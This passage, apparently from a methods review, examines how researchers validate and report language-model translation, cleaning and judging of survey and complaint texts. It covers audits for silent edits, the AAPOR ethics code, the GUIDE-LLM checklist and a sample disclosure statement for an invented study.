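Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to judge which of two texts sounded more certain. They labelled the texts "Text A" and "Text B", without indicating which was the original, and ran each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts were opposite, they counted the pair as a tie. They also had 129 people rate 240 pairs. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical person's had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. However, people agreed only weakly with one another (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the model did better than a typical rater on a question that people find hard. The model is good enough for comparing rates across thousands of texts, but not for settling a single complaint.

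*Decodability Is Not Validity* checked two judges against human labels. Of the edits both judges accepted, 94% were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits they judged. But they also rejected half of the correct edits, sometimes for faults that the human labels didn't cover. In an audit, each false alarm takes up a bilingual reader's time.

The question a judge model is asked can matter more than which model is used. Oksanen read 117 back-translations and compared his verdicts with the results of two automatic methods. Simple rules that looked for the planted words matched his verdicts in 85% of cases, while a model asked whether the texts had the same meaning matched them in 66%. For weakened obligations, the model matched them in only 44% of cases, because it usually treated "must" and "should" as equivalent.

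A team can test its tools by planting edits in translations that bilingual readers have approved, then counting how many each tool finds. For instance, it could replace "crooks" with "unhelpful people" in 100 complaints. It should also count the alarms each tool raises on approved translations without planted edits. Oksanen trained a small model to compare English passages directly with their translations, and the model found 91% of the planted errors. But only one of 20 alarms it raised on real Finnish translations pointed to a real difference. Most of the others came from the ordinary Finnish way of expressing an obligation, which the model had learned to treat as an error.

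## What researchers report and what they should report

Readers of a published study rarely see the source texts or the processed ones, so they depend on the methods section to learn that a model changed the texts and whether anyone checked the result.

### What leading journals publish

Desai and colleagues collected 2,143 papers published between 2022 and 2025 in eight leading journals covering political science, sociology, psychology and human behaviour. In 27 of them, researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept, such as the sentiment of a post. These 27 papers contained 50 measurement tasks. For eight tasks, in six papers, the researchers reported no validation, and five of those tasks supplied data for a paper's main study.

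Of the 27 papers, 26 named the model, but often only by a product name such as "ChatGPT", which covers many versions. The prompt appeared in 22 papers and the sampling settings in 11. Only ten explained what the researchers did when the model refused or gave an unusable answer. Readers can't tell whether the other 17 studies had any such cases.

One team discarded the texts that triggered a content filter, and another reran the model until it returned a number. Discarding texts is especially risky in a study of hostility, because the most hostile texts are the most likely to trigger a filter. One paper in the collection showed that removing refusals did not affect its results, but Desai and colleagues caution that this may not hold elsewhere.

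The audit left out translation and other processing, so it can't show how often published studies rely on model-processed text or how often they disclose it. Researchers may report processing even less thoroughly, since they can easily regard it as mere preparation, but that is a guess.

### Rules for survey researchers

Members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) pledge to follow its ethics code, and the association can investigate alleged violations. In June 2026 the members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which now obliges researchers to "disclose the use of AI for data collection or data processing". Researchers must name the task (the examples include "cleaning data") and say at which step they validated the output and how. If they don't know, they must say so. The wording is broad enough to include translation and anonymisation,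 and the Code applies to interviews and focus groups as well as questionnaires.

However, researchers have to report little detail. If they use a model to code answers, they must name the software and give its parameters or decision rules, but this isn't required for translation or cleaning. A team could comply by writing that AI translated the answers and a researcher compared 50 of them with the originals, without saying what the researcher found.

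The new rule grew out of a task force's proposals. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) also recommend a longer list of "enhanced" disclosures, including the model's version, the dates of use, the prompts, the settings and any known biases. They urge journals to require these disclosures for publication. When the report came out in May 2026, they were developing an online form for them.

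Rothschild and colleagues consider labelling and statistical modelling riskier than transcription or translation, because labels and models shape the conclusions directly "rather than merely facilitating data preparation". This ranking is doubtful for open-ended answers, since a bad translation affects every later label. The task force does warn that a model cleaning open answers may remove valid nuance.

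It also cites a test in which GPT-4o corrected the spelling of about 50,000 open-ended survey answers and found 85% to 90% of the errors that human reviewers had noted. That figure doesn't show how many correct words the model changed, which a team would need to know to rule out silent edits.

The task force generally exempts models that help to write or translate a questionnaire, because anyone can inspect the finished questionnaire. By the same reasoning, researchers should disclose more when a model translates answers, because readers can't judge a translated answer without the source text.

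### A checklist for behavioural and social science

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) present the GUIDE-LLM checklist in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They had 68 experts rate 29 candidate items. After revisions, 80 experts voted on the remaining 22 items, and the 14 that more than two-thirds of voters supported became the core of the checklist.

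GUIDE-LLM clearly covers processing. Its first item is the model's purpose, with examples including "transcription, translation, data extraction, or data cleaning". Researchers then report the exact version, the date of access, the settings and the prompt. They also describe how people validated the output, including how they selected the texts to check, and state whether they excluded any data because the output was unusable. GUIDE-LLM mentions anonymisation under the handling of personal data.

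One rejected item covers whether the model might behave differently across groups, languages or contexts in ways that affect the conclusions. This matters a great deal for edited text. The item received 60% of the votes and is now optional. According to Feuerriegel and colleagues, several experts explained informally that they had voted against items because they apply only to some studies, not because they are unimportant. The item plainly applies to a study that compares German- and Turkish-speaking tenants through translations.

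Feuerriegel and colleagues intend the checklist for uses that are "integral to the research design rather than minor or purely editorial". This includes using a model to clean transcripts if the team then analyses the cleaned text, because the model has edited the data and not just the paper. A team could wrongly leave this use out because removing "um" and fixing punctuation sounds editorial.

Reporting can also be incomplete when researchers use a model both to translate answers and to score them. GUIDE-LLM allows a separate entry for each use, and researchers should make both. If they give a single entry for human validation, readers may see close agreement between the model's scores and the coders' and not realize that nobody checked the translation.

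Researchers have begun to use the checklist. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) completes most items in a line or two and warns that the model names used in its requests may later refer to something else. According to the entry on human oversight in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), two of the authors compared the model's texts with expert-written ones before showing them to participants. Both studies used models for purposes other than processing respondents' words, but they show that a useful entry can be short.

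### Guidance from other fields

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to disclose any use of a model in a study, including which model they used, how and where. The requirement is broad enough to cover processing. Health researchers have published a plan to extend a standard checklist for interview studies to language models.

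For multilingual text collections, Zaghouani recommends data statements, which record the language variety and dialect of the texts and describe the speakers and annotators. This information also helps researchers study silent edits. If a corpus is labelled only "English", nobody can check whether a cleaning model changed African American English more than standard English.

The table compares what the two main sets of rules require for a processing step. The middle column combines the task force's basic and enhanced lists.

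| Information | AAPOR's Code | AAPOR task force | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Required | Required | Core item |
| Model version | No | Enhanced list | Core item |
| Prompt | No | Enhanced list | Core item |
| Human validation | Required | Required | Core item |
| Excluded data | Required | No | Core item |
| Differences between groups | No | Known biases only | Optional |
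| Whether the team kept the source texts | No | No | No |
| Whether the people checking read the source texts | No | No | No |

A team can follow all of these rules without mentioning the source texts when it describes its validation, though a careful team might mention them anyway. Under the rules, checks by coders who read only English translations would count as human validation.

### A minimum statement

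The evidence on silent edits suggests nine things that readers need to know about a processing step.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model and exact version | When nine models polished posts against feminism, the share that changed sides ranged from 17% to 61%. |
| Dates of use | A provider can change a model without changing its name. |
| Full prompt | A request to paraphrase hid far more of learners' native-language traces than a request to correct grammar. |
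| Settings | Making models always choose the most probable word led to more changes in certainty. |
| Which texts the model processed | Translating only one group's answers can create a false difference between groups. |
| Refusals and exclusions, by group | A filter blocked a sentence about an explosion in one target language but not in another. |
| Whether the team kept the source texts | Without them, nobody can find or undo an edit. |
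| Audit results, by group | A model may soften one language more than another. |
| Whether coders read the source texts | Coders can't notice an insult that is missing from the translation they read. |

Here is such a statement for the invented study of 5,000 tenants' complaints, including the results of its paired audit:

> We analysed 5,000 written complaints, 4,000 in German and 1,000 in Turkish. From 2 to 4 November 2026, we translated all of them into English with Model X, version 2026-10-15. We sent each complaint in a separate request, with the reasoning effort set to low and no system message. The provider does not let users set the temperature. The full prompt was: "Translate this complaint into English. Keep insults, threats and mistakes as strong as they are in the original. Return only the translation." The model returned nothing for 14 German complaints (0.35%) and 21 Turkish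 ones (2.1%). A professional translated these, and we excluded no complaints. Bilingual coders scored the hostility of 400 German and 400 Turkish complaints from 0 to 4, in the original and in translation. We oversampled extreme, dialectal and sensitive complaints and weighted the results to match the full collection. In translation, average hostility fell from 1.24 to 1.06 for German (a drop of 0.18 ± 0.11) and from 1.24 to 0.84 for Turkish (0.40 ± 0.10). The same model scored all 5,000 translations, using the prompt in the appendix, and we corrected its scores using the coders' scores for the source texts. We will keep the source texts and translations on a restricted server until 2036, and other researchers can apply to read them.

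This fits in a methods appendix and changes how a reader would interpret the study. It shows that the softening was uneven and that refusals were six times as common in Turkish, so dropping the refused complaints would have affected one group more than the other. A longer version could add scores for human translations of the audited complaints as a baseline.

A team that has done no audit can still write most of the statement. It should write "We did not compare the translations with the source texts" in place of the results. AAPOR already expects researchers to say so if they took no steps to ensure data quality.

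### The burden on small teams

Filling in reporting forms is a burden for researchers without staff, such as a doctoral student with 40 interviews. The experts who shaped GUIDE-LLM repeatedly raised this concern, which is one reason the checklist shrank from 29 items to 14. Most of the information takes almost no effort to record at the time. The model version, settings and prompt are usually in the script that sends the requests, and a program can count empty outputs. The GUIDE-LLM instructions recommend completing the checklist during the research because details such as the model version are easy to overlook later.

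At one minute per text, scoring both versions of 800 complaints in the audit takes about 27 hours, and reading the pairs side by side takes longer still. A small team can read fewer pairs and report how many it read. If it reads 100 randomly chosen pairs and finds no bad edits, the true rate could still be about 3%, which is weak assurance but much better than none. The team can also reduce the work by running less text through a model. The student may not need a model to clean 40 interviews, or could use a script that removes only "um" and "uh".

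Requiring a full audit from everyone would disadvantage teams without bilingual colleagues, who often need machine translation most. A reasonable standard is to require disclosure from everyone and expect a larger audit when the main finding depends on tone or on a comparison between languages.

### Privacy rules

Ethics boards and data protection law may forbid a team to share its source texts. The team can make the minimum statement without sharing them. It has to say whether it still has the texts, and the audit results it reports are averages that identify nobody. Dzialets and colleagues could not publish their participants' answers, but they could have reported how many translations they checked and how many were wrong.

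Sharing the source texts can be dangerous even when names are removed. AAPOR expects its members to make datasets available on request with identifying variables removed, but also to consider what readily available AI tools could do with the information they release. Restricted access is safer than publication for interviews that a model with web search can trace to a person.

Some teams have to delete their source texts after a fixed period. They should do the audit before the deadline, keep the scores, and state when they deleted the texts. Deletion prevents later researchers from looking for edits that the team missed, but protecting the participants matters more.

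Under GUIDE-LLM, a team that sends texts to a hosted model also reports whether participants consented to this and whether the provider stores the texts.

### Models that disappear

Disclosing the exact version of a model helps readers recognise possible bias, even after the provider has withdrawn that model. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that companies can change or end access without notice, and that reporting the settings does not guarantee that anyone can reproduce a result. Rothschild and colleagues reply that exact replication is almost never possible in surveys anyway.

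If a team saves the texts from both before and after a processing step, anyone with access can examine the edits without running the model again. Keeping both versions is more important when the model is withdrawn.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that research with language models is most meaningfully replicated when independent teams run the same specification on other models or later versions. If a difference between German- and Turkish-speaking tenants appears with one translator and vanishes with three others, the first translator probably caused it. If the difference appears with all four, a bias they share may still be the cause.

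Reporting is harder when a survey platform translates or cleans answers with a model it does not name. Researchers may not know the model's version or the prompt, and may not even realize that a model was involved. Rothschild and colleagues advise them to state what they don't know and why, and to consider this opacity when choosing a platform. A platform that doesn't keep the original answers is a poor choice for an analysis that depends on exact wording.

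### Disclosure as a formality

Researchers may come to paste the same paragraph into every paper. Feuerriegel and colleagues concede that people can reduce any checklist to box-ticking, but they argue that researchers often leave out even essential details, such as the exact model version, and that a short list of reminders can prevent this. The gaps that Desai and colleagues found support the claim that details are often left out. GUIDE-LLM is based on expert votes, not on a comparison of studies with and without it, so it is unclear whether using it leads to more accurate findings.

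The risk depends on what a statement has to contain. A team can write "researchers reviewed the translations" after glancing at five of them. It can report that average hostility fell by 0.40 points in Turkish and 0.18 in German only if it has scored both versions or invented the numbers. Reviewers can also ask for the scores, even when they can't see the texts.

Desai and colleagues want journals to develop explicit guidelines and reviewers to help enforce them. If a study uses processed texts, an editor could begin by asking the authors to report who compared them with the originals and what they found.
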